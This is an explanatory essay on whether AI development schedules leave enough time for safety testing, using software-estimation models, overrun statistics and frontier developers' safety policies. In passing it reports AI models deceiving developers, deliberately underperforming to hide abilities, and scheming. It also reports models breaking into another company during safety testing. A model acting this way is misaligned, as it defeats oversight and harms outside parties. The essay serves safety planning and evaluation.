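# Judging whether AI development schedules leave enough time for safety work

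## What makes a schedule compressed or infeasible

An AI development schedule sets dates for the training, testing, use and release of an AI system. Safety work is the part of the schedule in which the developer finds out what harm the system could do and puts protections in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. The practical problem is to tell whether a schedule leaves enough time for safety work before its dates arrive.

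Software engineers have asked for decades what makes a schedule for ordinary programs compressed or infeasible, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Their terms apply to AI models without much trouble, but it is unclear how well their numbers do, since a model learns from data instead of being written line by line.

### Effort, duration and three kinds of date

Effort is the amount of labour a job takes, and duration is the calendar time it occupies. Estimators measure effort in person-months, each being one person working for one month. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), which describes a model for estimating software cost, sets a person-month at 152 hours. It gives the example of a project that takes 50 person-months of effort over 11 months. That averages between four and five people, but 50 people could not necessarily finish the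 same project in one month.

Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task among themselves without needing to communicate, as in reaping wheat. When each step has to wait for the one before it, extra workers make no difference. He compared this to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. He thought debugging and system testing were the parts of a software schedule most constrained by sequence, because someone has to find a fault before anyone can fix it. A developer that brings in thirty more testers two weeks before a launch may therefore get very little more done by the launch.

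The date itself can also mean several things. McConnell (2006), in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, separates three:

- A target is the date somebody wants, such as having a version ready to show at a trade fair in May.
- An estimate is a prediction of how long the work will take.
- A commitment is a promise to deliver something defined, at a stated quality, by a date.

McConnell observes that executives who ask for an estimate often want a commitment or a plan to hit the target. A target can be desirable, even mandatory, and still be out of reach. *Learn to Estimate*, in 97 Things Every X Should Know, quotes his statement that the main purpose of estimation is to determine whether a project's targets are realistic, which is the use that matters here.

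Confusing the three produces bad evidence as well as bad plans. *Software effort estimation terminology* (Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2005) examined projects in one Norwegian company whose staff had all supposedly recorded their "most likely" effort. Projects with true most-likely estimates used on average 11% more effort than estimated, while those whose staff had quietly added a buffer for risk used 8% less. Comparing the raw figures would have made one group of estimators look much better than the other, but the two were about equally accurate once the buffers were removed.

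### Feasible, compressed, infeasible

The nominal schedule is the duration that a given amount of work would normally take with suitable staff and no pressure to finish early. Dividing the planned duration by it gives the compression ratio. Suppose that testing a model, fixing what the tests turn up and testing again would normally take 12 weeks, and the plan allows 9:

9 ÷ 12 = 0.75

A quarter of the time has gone. (The wording in this field is treacherous. The COCOMO II manual calls a schedule at 75% of nominal a "schedule compression of 75%", where most readers would say 25%.)

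A schedule is feasible if it allows at least the nominal duration. It is compressed if it is shorter than that but the team can still meet it, at extra cost or by leaving work out. It is infeasible if the team has no realistic chance of completing the required work by the deadline. Because the nominal duration is an estimate, there is little practical difference between a ratio of planned to nominal duration of 0.97 and one of 1.03.

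Estimating tools differ on when a compressed schedule becomes impossible. Yang, Chen and colleagues compared four of them in *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*. PRICE-S and COCOMO II add a cost penalty for shortening the schedule, though COCOMO II's scale stops at a 25% cut from the nominal duration. SLIM defines an "impossible region", and SEER-SEM treats any schedule below its calculated minimum as impossible.

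The same study gives a reason to calculate the ratio rather than ask the people on the project. For 161 finished projects, Yang and colleagues divided the actual duration by the nominal duration that COCOMO II computed, then compared the result with each project's own rating of its schedule. The two matched in 26 cases. Of the 99 projects that rated their schedule "nominal", 19 took less than 77% of the computed duration. Some of the mismatch must come from error in the model's estimates, but the researchers guess that people who didn't know the proper duration wrote down "nominal", and that sounds right.

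The "with work left out" part of the definition of a compressed schedule is hard to check, because a project that skips work can still finish on time. Grimstad and colleagues describe a project on which one of them was solution architect. About 40 people were changing five live systems against a fixed deadline. Changes to one system ran two weeks late, and because that system was on the critical path (the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the earliest possible finish), the whole project fell two weeks behind. The team still delivered every function on time and on budget by cutting testing. Only minor failures followed, which the researchers attributed to luck, and a survey of project performance would have recorded no overrun. Brooks had already described how a team silently trims a late task through hasty design and incomplete testing unless a manager openly trims or reschedules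 it.

When judging an AI development schedule, knowing which work must come before launch matters more than calculating how long it will take. A company can release a trained model on almost any day it likes, so a launch date alone is hardly ever infeasible. It can become infeasible when combined with a list of work that must be finished first. If the list is fixed and the team drops a required test to make the date, the plan was infeasible and the company launched anyway. If nobody wrote the list down, the same plan passes for compressed, or even feasible.

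### How a frontier model is made

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make them in stages that often overlap.

Developers first collect and clean the training data. During pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples and gradually learns their patterns, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. In post-training, developers refine it with further training on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises those they don't. They typically alternate between post-training and tests until the results meet their specifications. Anthropic describes the same order for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September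 2026, with pretraining on large, diverse datasets followed by substantial post-training.

During training, developers save versions of the model called checkpoints. They can start testing these before training ends. Meta's safety policy provides for a first set of evaluations on an early checkpoint, and Google DeepMind's allows for tests at the end of a pretraining or post-training run. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document in which it publishes the model's test results, has a separate section on "iterative model evaluations."

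When tests expose a fault, the developer fixes it, often with more training, and tests again. Engineers also connect the model to other components, such as filters that block harmful requests and software that lets it use tools. The developer then deploys the model internally (for use by its own staff and systems) or externally (for use by customers or the public), and continues to monitor and update it.

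### The three dates that bind

The deadline for safety work can be the start of a training run, the first internal use of the model, or its public launch. Developers need to finish different work by each of these dates.

Before a training run starts, the developer needs security strong enough to prevent theft of the model, and tests ready to detect dangerous abilities as they appear. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' policies by an organisation that itself tests models, gives two reasons: it is hazardous to keep training a model that is gaining dangerous abilities if thieves could copy it, and some risks, such as a model learning to deceive its developers about its aims, may be detectable and fixable only during training. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" capability level,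 whatever the plans for release. Magic, which builds coding models, committed to halting further development if its models passed set benchmark scores before its dangerous-capability tests were ready.

Outsiders most easily overlook the date of first internal use. METR pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that many companies' policies concentrated on testing before public launch. That approach suits cars and toys, whose main danger is to the customer, but a frontier model can do damage inside the company, where it often has access to training infrastructure, security controls and private code (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). METR argued that developers should, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Companies gave varying accounts of their practice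 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025). One reported that external safety tests came before broad internal deployment, another that they came after it, and a third that only the tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence came before it.

The interval between internal use and launch has varied widely. Delaney and colleagues put it at roughly six months for GPT-4. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. It released the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, with no plan for general sale. A model like that may never launch publicly, so a plan that ties all its testing to launch may leave the testing without a deadline.

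Public launch is the deadline most visible to outsiders, and some testers say their time with a model before it has shrunk from weeks to days (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). The same article reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing, a case that fits none of the usual deadlines. Some security work therefore has to be done before testing starts.

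### What counts as safety work

A schedule that carries a single line reading "safety testing" is hiding at least seven jobs.

1. Capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or automating cyberattacks. They include elicitation, the work of getting the model to show its full ability through extra training, better prompts and tools. Without elicitation the tests can come out far too low. OpenAI's policy calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, which may mean preparing a separate variant of the model.
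2. Alignment tests look at what the model does of its own accord: whether it deceives, or deliberately underperforms to hide an ability. Delaney and colleagues include "honeypot" evaluations, which offer the model a staged opportunity to misbehave.
3. In red-teaming, people attack the model and its protections as a real adversary would.
4. Safeguards are the protections themselves, among them training to refuse harmful requests, filters, monitoring and limits on access. All 12 policies that METR compared include them.
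5. Security protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Eleven of the 12 policies cover it.
6. Retesting checks that a safeguard or fix worked. Amazon's policy, for example, provides for evaluating a model again once safeguards are on.
7. In the decision, somebody with the authority to say no reads the results and rules on whether to go ahead. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to describe how they review risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI undertake to proceed only if the risks are acceptable.

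A plan in which the last test result arrives on the morning of the launch leaves no room to decide against launching. The decision whether to launch is easy to leave off a chart because it looks like a meeting.

The size of these jobs depends on what the developer has promised. As of December 2025, xAI's policy based its bar for deployment partly on fixed scores. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries and be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Under its own policy, OpenAI aimed to approximate everything a capable adversary could extract from the model. These promises require very different amounts of work, so a launch date that leaves plenty of time to meet one could leave far too little for the other.

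The list of safety tasks can also grow during a project. OpenAI reported in 2026 that failures by a model built to work alone for long periods led the company to write new evaluations, improve the model's alignment and add monitoring before restoring even limited access. A plan drawn up before the failures could not have properly estimated how long that work would take.

### Who can see the plan

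Only the developer's staff can see the full plan, including its dates, staffing, computing budget and test results as they come in. An external evaluator sees the model it receives and knows how long it has to test it. Regulators see what companies must report by law. Under SB 53, large developers send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text. Three months is about twice as long as Mythos Preview spent in internal use before its announcement, so a quarterly summary could easily reach the regulator after the pre-announcement period it was meant to cover. The contents of these summaries are also loosely defined. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on models that companies use internally.

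Everyone else has to work backwards from published documents. The Mythos Preview interval is the time between a date in Anthropic's system card and the date of the model's announcement. For GPT-5, OpenAI's system card shows that METR had access for three weeks before launch, though Delaney and colleagues caution that OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer. Outsiders can sometimes use such documents to work out how much time a company allowed, which is the numerator of the compression ratio. No system card gives the denominator, the time the work should have taken, so it has to be estimated.

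## Estimating the shortest workable duration from the amount of work

Engineers can estimate the shortest workable duration of an ordinary software project from the amount of work in it. They use parametric models, which are formulas fitted to the records of finished projects. The estimator enters the size of the program and ratings of the job and the team, and the formulas give the effort and then the duration. COCOMO II is the easiest model to examine because the University of Southern California team that made it published all of it. The equations behind SEER-SEM, another parametric model, are a trade secret.

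### From lines of code to months

Barry Boehm published the first version of COCOMO in 1981, based on 63 projects at the aerospace company TRW. The 2000 version was fitted to 161 projects. An estimate takes four steps.

1. Count the size in thousands of lines of source code.
2. Rate five conditions: how familiar this kind of product is, how flexible the requirements are, how much of the design risk the team has already resolved, how well the people involved cooperate, and how mature the organisation's processes are. Each rating carries a number, and the exponent E is 0.91 plus a hundredth of their sum. When E is above 1, doubling the size more than doubles the effort, because a bigger team spends more of its time communicating and fitting parts together.
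3. Calculate the effort in person-months as 2.94 × size^E, then adjust it with a set of multipliers. If a failure of the software would risk human life, for example, the reliability multiplier adds 26%.
4. Calculate the duration in months as 3.67 × effort^F, where F is 0.28 + 0.2 × (E − 0.91).

For a program of 100,000 lines with average ratings throughout, all the multipliers are 1 and the five conditions sum to 18.97, which makes E about 1.10 and F about 0.318.

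Effort = 2.94 × 100^1.0997 ≈ 465 person-months

Duration = 3.67 × 465^0.318 ≈ 26 months

That is the nominal schedule, with an average staff of 18. (The manual from the USC Center for Software Engineering works the same case with an exponent of 1.15, which it considers average for a large project, and gets 587 person-months and almost 30 months. Two readings of "average" are nearly four months apart.)

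F is close to one third, so duration grows roughly with the cube root of effort. In an example with the same exponent from Softstar Systems, which sells estimating software, 42.3 person-months of work take 12.1 months. The 100,000-line program needs 11 times as much work as that example but only a little over twice as much time, provided that the manager can find enough people.

The estimated duration depends on the estimated size of the program, which can be very uncertain. An older edition of the USC Center for Software Engineering manual says that at the very start of a project, engineers may know the size of what they are building only to within a factor of four. The nominal duration of the program in the example would be 42 months if it were four times as large and 16 months if it were a quarter of the size. That spread is much wider than the 25% cut that people argue about. Because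 of this uncertainty, *KBSA Life Cycle Evaluation* (Boehm, Brown and Bose, 1999) describes COCOMO II as producing ranges of estimates, with a width that depends on how much the estimator knows.

### The price of a 25% cut

COCOMO II applies a separate effort multiplier to shortened schedules, 1.14 at 85% of the nominal duration and 1.43 at 75%. Cutting the example project's schedule to 75% gives about 19 months and 665 person-months. This saves six and a half months, but it takes 200 more person-months and raises the average staff from 18 to 34.

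According to the manual, the team on an accelerated project puts more effort into the early phases, to eliminate risks and refine the design, and more into the later ones, to run testing and documentation in parallel. The 1.43 figure therefore applies to a project planned to run fast from the beginning. It is of little use for estimating the extra work when a team learns in month 20 that it has to finish in month 22.

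Larry Putnam, who developed the SLIM model in the 1970s, arrived at a far steeper penalty. His "software equation" is usually written as:

Size = C × effort^(1/3) × duration^(4/3)

C is the organisation's productivity. If size and productivity stay fixed, effort is inversely proportional to the fourth power of duration. Cutting the duration to 75% therefore multiplies the effort by (1 ÷ 0.75)^4, or about 3.2. The example would then need about 1,470 person-months and an average of 76 people.

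Other researchers have found a much weaker trade-off between duration and labour. Gaffney, Valerdi and Ross (2009), in *Approaches to Calculating Systems Engineering Schedule in Parametric Cost Models*, fitted an equation of the same form as Putnam's to three sets of project data. Putnam's exponent was 4, but they got 0.88 from one set and 0.085 from another. In the third set, projects that took longer also used more labour, so there was no trade-off.

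The table applies each multiplier to the same 465 person-months and 19.4 months.

| Relation | Multiplier for a 25% cut | Person-months | Average staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffney and colleagues, flattest trade-off | 1.02 | 477 | 25 |
| COCOMO, 1981 version | 1.23 | 572 | 29 |
| Gaffney and colleagues, steepest trade-off | 1.29 | 600 | 31 |
| COCOMO II | 1.43 | 665 | 34 |
| Yang and colleagues, from the 161 projects | 1.94 | 903 | 47 |
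| Putnam | 3.16 | 1,470 | 76 |

### Why the models disagree

Researchers have to compare different projects, because nobody builds the same large system once at a normal pace and again in a hurry. They then have to hope that the formula accounts for the projects' other differences. Gaffney and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a finished project was compressed, and that an association between effort and duration does not show which caused the other. Projects that run into trouble tend to take longer and cost more, which could easily hide a real trade-off between time and cost.

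The evidence on compression itself is also thin. To get their 1.94, Yang and colleagues divided each project's actual effort by the effort COCOMO II predicted without its schedule multiplier, grouped the projects by how compressed their own staff had rated them, and took the median of each group. The most compressed group had only about a dozen projects, and the same study found the staff ratings unreliable. When the researchers repeated the calculation on a later, overlapping database, they got 1.62.

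Putnam's curve has a different weakness. It applies the same power law to every schedule cut, however small. At 85% of the nominal schedule, it nearly doubles the effort, while COCOMO II adds 14%. PRICE-S, another commercial model, adds no penalty within about 10% of its reference schedule. A column on Putnam's model in Communications of the ACM attributes the steep rise to "optional chaos", meaning work that a rushed project creates for itself without adding anything to the product. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the exponent should be 4.

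*Software Intensive Systems Data Quality and Estimation Research* (Boehm, 2012), a manual for US military cost analysts, passes on the advice to use at least two models whenever possible. Here, two models would mostly show how little anyone knows about the cost of shortening a schedule. Both would still indicate that cutting the schedule by a quarter without changing the budget is a mistake.

### How tools mark a duration as impossible

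Taken literally, Putnam's equation allows any duration. It implies that a team could write the 100,000 lines in a month with over 200 million person-months of effort. An estimating tool needs another rule to exclude such answers.

Putnam's second relation can serve as a limit on how short a schedule can be. It divides the effort in person-years by the cube of the duration in years, which measures how quickly a project takes on staff. According to Boehm, this build-up number ranges from 8, for entirely new software with many interfaces, to 27, for rebuilt software. For a given project, effort is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the duration, so the build-up number is inversely proportional to the seventh power. Cutting the duration by 25% multiplies the number by 7.5, which would take a new system from 8 to 60, more than twice the top of the range. As a schedule is shortened,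 it requires people to join faster than the project can absorb them long before it exhausts the budget.

SLIM has built-in limits that reject schedules that are too short. SEER-SEM, which grew out of a model by Randall Jensen, bases its minimum duration on what it treats as the optimal schedule. Its reference schedule is therefore already the shortest it allows, whereas COCOMO II's nominal schedule can be shortened. A plan at 90% of "the model's schedule" could be impossible according to one tool and only slightly more expensive according to another.

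The column in Communications of the ACM adds a test that doesn't require a model. If the short schedule requires more staff than the company can get in time, it is infeasible whatever the calculation gives. For work that needs rare specialists, this staffing limit may well apply before the calculated one.

### The claim that nothing finishes below 75%

The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM (2019), argued that the limit deserves to be called a theorem. A well-managed project can finish up to 25% sooner than its nominal schedule by spending more, but no amount of money will shorten it further. He wrote that this is apparently "a universal constant of software engineering." He credited the result to Boehm's early work and to McConnell's 2006 book, which plots the curves from several published studies and cost models. According to Meyer, the cost of finishing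 sooner varies between the curves, but none shows a reduction of more than a quarter.

Some of this evidence overlaps. Boehm's 1981 model already had 75% as its most compressed rating, and COCOMO II kept it, so neither scale can show what happens at 65%. Jensen also drew on COCOMO, and SEER-SEM is based on Jensen's model. Related models can repeat the same assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent measurements.

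The study of 161 projects gives some reason to doubt a hard limit. Of the 99 projects whose schedules were reported as nominal, 19 had taken less than 77% of the duration COCOMO II computed. In the later database, Yang and colleagues found 7 such projects out of 77. They also proposed extending the rating scale to cover cuts of more than 25%, which suggests that some projects make cuts that large.

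These cases don't refute the limit either. Of the same 99 projects, 30 took at least 22% longer than the computed duration. The formula misses by wide margins in both directions, so some of the 19 may have needed less time than it computed, and others may have left work out. This makes the limit hard to test, because whenever a project finishes in 60% of its nominal time, a defender can answer that the nominal time was wrong.

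Yang and colleagues' firmer finding is that many more projects had very compressed schedules by calculation than were reported to have them. They conclude that people generally underestimate how much they have compressed their schedules.

A floor probably exists, since some tasks have to wait for others, but there is little reason to expect it at the same percentage for every project. The Communications of the ACM column takes this view, arguing that projects near their limits become unpredictable, so engineers can know that a project will break without being able to say where. The 75% figure is still useful as a line below which a plan needs better evidence than a manager's confidence. If the ratio is 0.6, the reviewer should ask which finished project of the same kind went that fast, and whether it completed all the work.

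### Brooks's law

The 75% figure limits how much time a manager can save by adding people from the start. Once a software project is already late, adding people makes it later, according to Brooks's law from The Mythical Man-Month.

Adding people to a team takes time away from the work in two main ways. New people need training from those already doing the work, and everyone then has more colleagues to coordinate with. A team of n people contains n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so going from 18 people to 34 raises the number of pairs from 153 to 561. Most pairs never need to talk, but Gaffney and colleagues also treat communication overhead as growing with the square of the number of people who must communicate, and they give this as part of the reason managers cannot keep dividing a project into parallel tasks.

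A small example shows when the law holds. Five testers have 20 person-weeks of work left, which will take them four weeks. The manager wants it done in three, so she adds three people. During training, the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of one experienced tester's time, so the team completes 3.5 person-weeks of work a week. After training, all eight work at full speed.

- If training takes two weeks, the team finishes in 3.6 weeks. It has gained a few days and still misses the date.
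- If training takes three weeks, the team finishes in 4.2 weeks, later than if the manager had done nothing.

The outcome depends on how long the training takes relative to the work remaining. The example leaves out time spent on coordination, which would make both results worse.

Meyer dismisses Brooks's law as a description of bad management. He argues that a competent manager can use a larger team to rescue a project, and he cites an earlier refutation by McConnell. He also notes that Brooks was writing only about projects that were already late, and that people wrongly quote him against adding staff at any stage. This second point is correct and important, because COCOMO II's 34-person project may be workable if the 34 people are available when needed.

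On late projects, though, the evidence tends to support Brooks. QSM, the company behind SLIM, keeps a large database of finished projects. Another column in Communications of the ACM reports QSM's finding that when larger projects using agile methods (working in short cycles with frequent releases) run into trouble, they do better if they add time than if they add staff or drop functions. QSM isn't neutral, because it sells estimates based on Putnam's steep curve, but the finding fits the arithmetic above. Adding people can help early on, when the tasks divide well and the newcomers need little training, but it becomes unlikely to help as the deadline approaches.

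### What carries over to AI models

AI projects also have a minimum duration, because that minimum depends on the order in which work must be done rather than on the product. Adding fifty engineers will not make a training run already under way finish sooner. Brooks's arithmetic also applies to a testing team that has to teach newcomers its tools. Doubling the safety team therefore only partly answers the objection that a schedule is too short, and less so as the launch gets closer.

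Lines of code can't be used to measure the size of an AI project, because a model's behaviour comes from training. There is also no accepted count of how much behaviour a team has to test. Even in ordinary software, the measure fails when machines write the code. The USC Center for Software Engineering manual describes a conversion project in which a tool automatically translated 80% of the code. The COCOMO estimate was 152 person-months, but the work took 35, so the centre now estimates translated code separately. Code written by AI systems presumably causes the same problem on a larger scale.

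Nobody has shown that the particular numbers hold for testing a trained model either. The 1.43, the fourth power and the 75% all come from projects in which people wrote programs. Even for ordinary software, the manual advises each organisation to refit at least two of the constants, the 2.94 and the 3.67, to its own finished projects. An AI developer could do something similar with its past rounds of safety testing if it had recorded when each one started, how many people worked on it and when the work actually finished.

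## Forecasting delay from the record of past projects

A planner who cannot measure how much work a round of safety testing will take can still check how late similar projects finished. If past rounds took 40% longer than planned, the next one probably will too, whatever caused the delays.

The record for ordinary software projects is long, but most of it concerns cost overruns, or how much spending exceeded the estimate. Only schedule overruns, or how much longer projects took than estimated, bear directly on a launch date.

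### How often and how far software projects run over

Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (2003), compared ten surveys and found that 60–80% of projects overran on effort, schedule or both. The average overrun was probably between 30% and 40%, but that figure measures effort and cost, not delay. Only one survey, by Jenkins and colleagues, gave an average schedule overrun, which was 22%. They interviewed managers at 23 large American organisations in the early 1980s about 72 projects, of which 65% finished late and 4% early.

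Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, examined 1,471 IT projects, 92% of them at public agencies. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six was a "black swan", their term for a rare and very damaging outlier. These projects went over budget by 200% on average and ran almost 70% over schedule.

A later and larger study, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects and found an even more lopsided pattern. The average project cost 1.8 times its estimate, but the median project came in on budget, and underruns were about as common as overruns. This contradicts the older surveys, in which most projects overran. The study included schedule data for only 962 projects.

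The table compares the two kinds of overrun. The first three rows come from earlier studies that Flyvbjerg and colleagues list, and the last from the 2011 article.

| Projects | Average cost overrun | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 72 from 23 organisations (Jenkins) | 67% | 22% |
| 32 from 5 organisations | 28% | 22% |
| 89 from 89 firms | 10% | 23% |
| The black swans among 1,471 | 200% | almost 70% |

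The first three schedule averages are nearly the same, probably partly by luck, but the cost averages differ by a factor of six, so one can't safely be converted into the other. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also list a company whose 106 projects took, on average, twice as long as estimated, and a study of 42 projects with average delays of 10% or 15%, depending on the development method. A fifth is a fair first guess for the delay of an ordinary software project, but one company's habits can make its delays very different.

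### The Standish figure

The best-known overrun statistic is much higher than any of these averages. The Standish Group (1995), a consultancy, reported that 52.7% of software projects would cost 189% of their original estimates. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, found that Standish had described this number inconsistently, sometimes as a cost of 189% of the estimate (an 89% overrun) and sometimes as a 189% overrun. One version also covered cancelled projects. When they sampled 50 web documents that quoted the figure, half used each reading.

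The sample was also suspect. The Standish Group had asked executives to share "failure stories", and it seems to have had no category for projects that came in under budget. It declined to explain how it chose its projects. Comparable surveys put the average cost overrun at about a third. Standish's figure fell from 142% in 1996 to 69% in 1998, and it's hard to believe the industry improved that much in two years.

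Jørgensen and Moløkken show how a bad benchmark can do harm, though they don't claim to have proved that the industry's average cost overrun of 189% is wrong. A report on a project that ran 146% over budget described the result as not that bad because it was below that average. An exaggerated figure for AI delays would give a laboratory with a poor record the same excuse.

### Why people underestimate their own work

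In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's belief that their own project will go to plan, even when they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it on university students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994).

Researchers asked 37 students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but those who finished took an average of 55.5 days, and four had still not finished two semesters later. The researchers also asked for a date assuming that everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half the students finished by that date.

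Another group thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 7% were about how earlier assignments had gone, and 3% were about what might go wrong.

The researchers then tried to correct the bias, using a computer assignment that took about an hour. Students who predicted without prompting expected to finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Asking other students to recall their earlier assignments before predicting made little difference. Another group worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, then described how that could plausibly happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

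The correction removed the bias but made the individual predictions no more accurate. They were still wrong by about two days on average, with the errors now balanced between too early and too late. In a launch plan, this kind of correction would give the right date on average over many launches but could still be badly wrong about the next one, so a planner needs a range of dates.

Outsiders, by contrast, overestimate how long work will take. Buehler and colleagues showed other students the unprompted group's predictions, along with some of the group's reasoning or its past record, and these observers expected the work to take 8.5 days. An external reviewer may be right that a laboratory's plan is too short and still overestimate the delay.

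These were small tasks that students did alone, though *Backward planning*, a later study, notes that researchers have found the same bias in work-related tasks. Thomas found in his doctoral thesis that people's time estimates were more accurate when they had already done all or much of the task. This is some evidence against the theory, because it suggests that people do use their experience. A team rerunning a familiar set of tests may well estimate the time correctly. I would expect a less accurate estimate from a team that has to invent the tests first.

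Some optimism is deliberate. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, separates optimism bias, an honest error, from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners distort the numbers to win approval. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), a paper on infrastructure, recommends better forecasting methods for planners who want accurate estimates. A manager who needs a short schedule to get a launch approved has little reason to use them.

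### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting bases a project's forecast on the results of similar finished projects instead of the planner's account of the project. Flyvbjerg presented the method's first practical use, forecasting the costs of large transport projects, and by 2011 it was mandatory for big public projects in the UK and Denmark, according to Flyvbjerg and Budzier. Applying it to a schedule takes four steps.

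1. Choose the class. The planner collects finished projects of the same kind, preferably before looking at how late each one was.
2. Build the distribution. For each project, the planner divides the actual duration by the planned duration and sorts the results.
3. Place the new project in it. The planner treats the project as an ordinary member of the class unless hard evidence shows that it is more or less risky. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that adjustments without objective evidence can let the optimism back in.
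4. Read off the uplift, which is the percentage to add to the plan for a chosen level of confidence.

Suppose that a laboratory has records of 20 rounds of safety testing. These ratios of actual to planned duration are invented:

0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.10, 1.15, 1.20, 1.25, 1.30, 1.35, 1.40, 1.50, 1.60, 1.80, 2.10, 2.60, 4.00

The team estimates that the next round will take 10 weeks, and nothing distinguishes it from past rounds. Fourteen of the 20 past rounds, or 70%, took at most 1.40 times as long as estimated, so the 70% date is 14 weeks away.

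| Confidence | Ratio | Uplift | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.20 | 20% | 12 weeks |
| 70% | 1.40 | 40% | 14 weeks |
| 80% | 1.60 | 60% | 16 weeks |
| 90% | 2.10 | 110% | 21 weeks |

A reviewer can also start from the launch date. If it is 11 weeks away, the ratio available is 1.10. Of the 20 rounds, 8 would have finished in time, so the plan has roughly a 40% chance of completing its testing before launch. With so few rounds, that figure could easily be off by ten percentage points either way, but even a 50% chance would be too low to rely on.

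The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian power project, notes that past results have another advantage because they include the effects of risks nobody had identified beforehand. A simulation of a single plan includes only the risks someone thought to include.

### What a fat tail does to averages and contingency

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme results are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that large IT overruns approximately follow a power law. For schedules, the fitted curve starts at 1.08 times the planned duration. Among projects later than that, the share whose ratio exceeds x is:

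(x ÷ 1.08)^−2.3

About 24% of these late projects would take more than twice as long as planned, and about 10% more than three times as long.

Cost overruns have a fatter tail than schedule overruns. The tail starts at twice the estimate and has an exponent of −1.3, which means that the variance is infinite and the average can change sharply as new projects are added. One small job in the data had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000, which alone adds about 6 percentage points to the average overrun of 4,677 projects. For part of the tail, the researchers conclude that no average exists. With the exponent they report for schedules, both the average and the variance exist, though the margin is small and the sample is much smaller.

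Even so, an average is a poor basis for a schedule. A single very late project affects it more than it affects a date based on the percentage of projects finished. In the invented example, the average ratio is 1.47. If the worst round had taken eight times its planned duration instead of four, the average would rise to 1.67, but the 70% date would not change.

Adding contingency, or spare time, to a plan also has diminishing returns. In the example, moving from the 50% date to the 70% date takes two more weeks, while moving from 80% to 90% takes five. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the estimates in their data typically included a contingency of no more than 15%, which would have covered 9 of the 20 rounds in the example. No practical margin covers the worst cases, so planners also need to decide in advance what happens to the launch if testing is unfinished.

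On this curve, about half of the projects still unfinished at 1.5 times their planned duration go on past twice the planned duration. A round of testing planned for 10 weeks and still unfinished in week 15 would therefore have roughly an even chance of running past week 20. Staff who say in week 15 that they are "nearly there" may be right, but the record gives little reason to assume so.

The cause of the fat tail is less certain. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that trouble in one component spreads to the components that depend on it. They simulated a system of 300 components and got a similar curve. But they had linked one component to 75 others and allowed a single overrun of up to 280 times the component's normal cost, so the resemblance is weak evidence. The idea is still plausible for AI models, where a late change to the model can mean repeating finished tests.

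### Problems with the record

The finished projects in a database are rarely a fair sample of all projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues contacted 367 firms, of which 29 agreed to share data. They left out terminated projects because organisations seldom track their final results, and they expect projects in general to do worse than the ones they studied. None of the ten surveys that Moløkken and Jørgensen reviewed used a random sample either.

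Projects can also overrun because of how proposals are selected, even when the estimators are unbiased. According to an article on InfoQ, a software news site, clients who choose the cheapest proposal tend to pick one that underestimates the work, but this tendency is absent when companies develop software in-house. Frontier developers mostly work in-house, but a similar effect could arise if executives choose between several test plans and favour the shortest.

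It is unclear whether the "planned" figures in the 2022 data were forecasts or targets. The budgets came out of negotiations inside each organisation, although they were typically presented as most likely costs. Some of the overruns may therefore reflect unrealistic targets rather than poor forecasting. Grimstad and colleagues found that textbooks and research papers often leave the meaning of "effort estimate" just as unclear.

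The ratios of actual to planned time on past projects apply to the next date only as long as executives set it the same way they set the previous ones. If a team has begun to add its own buffer, adding the full uplift for past delays as well will count the same delay twice.

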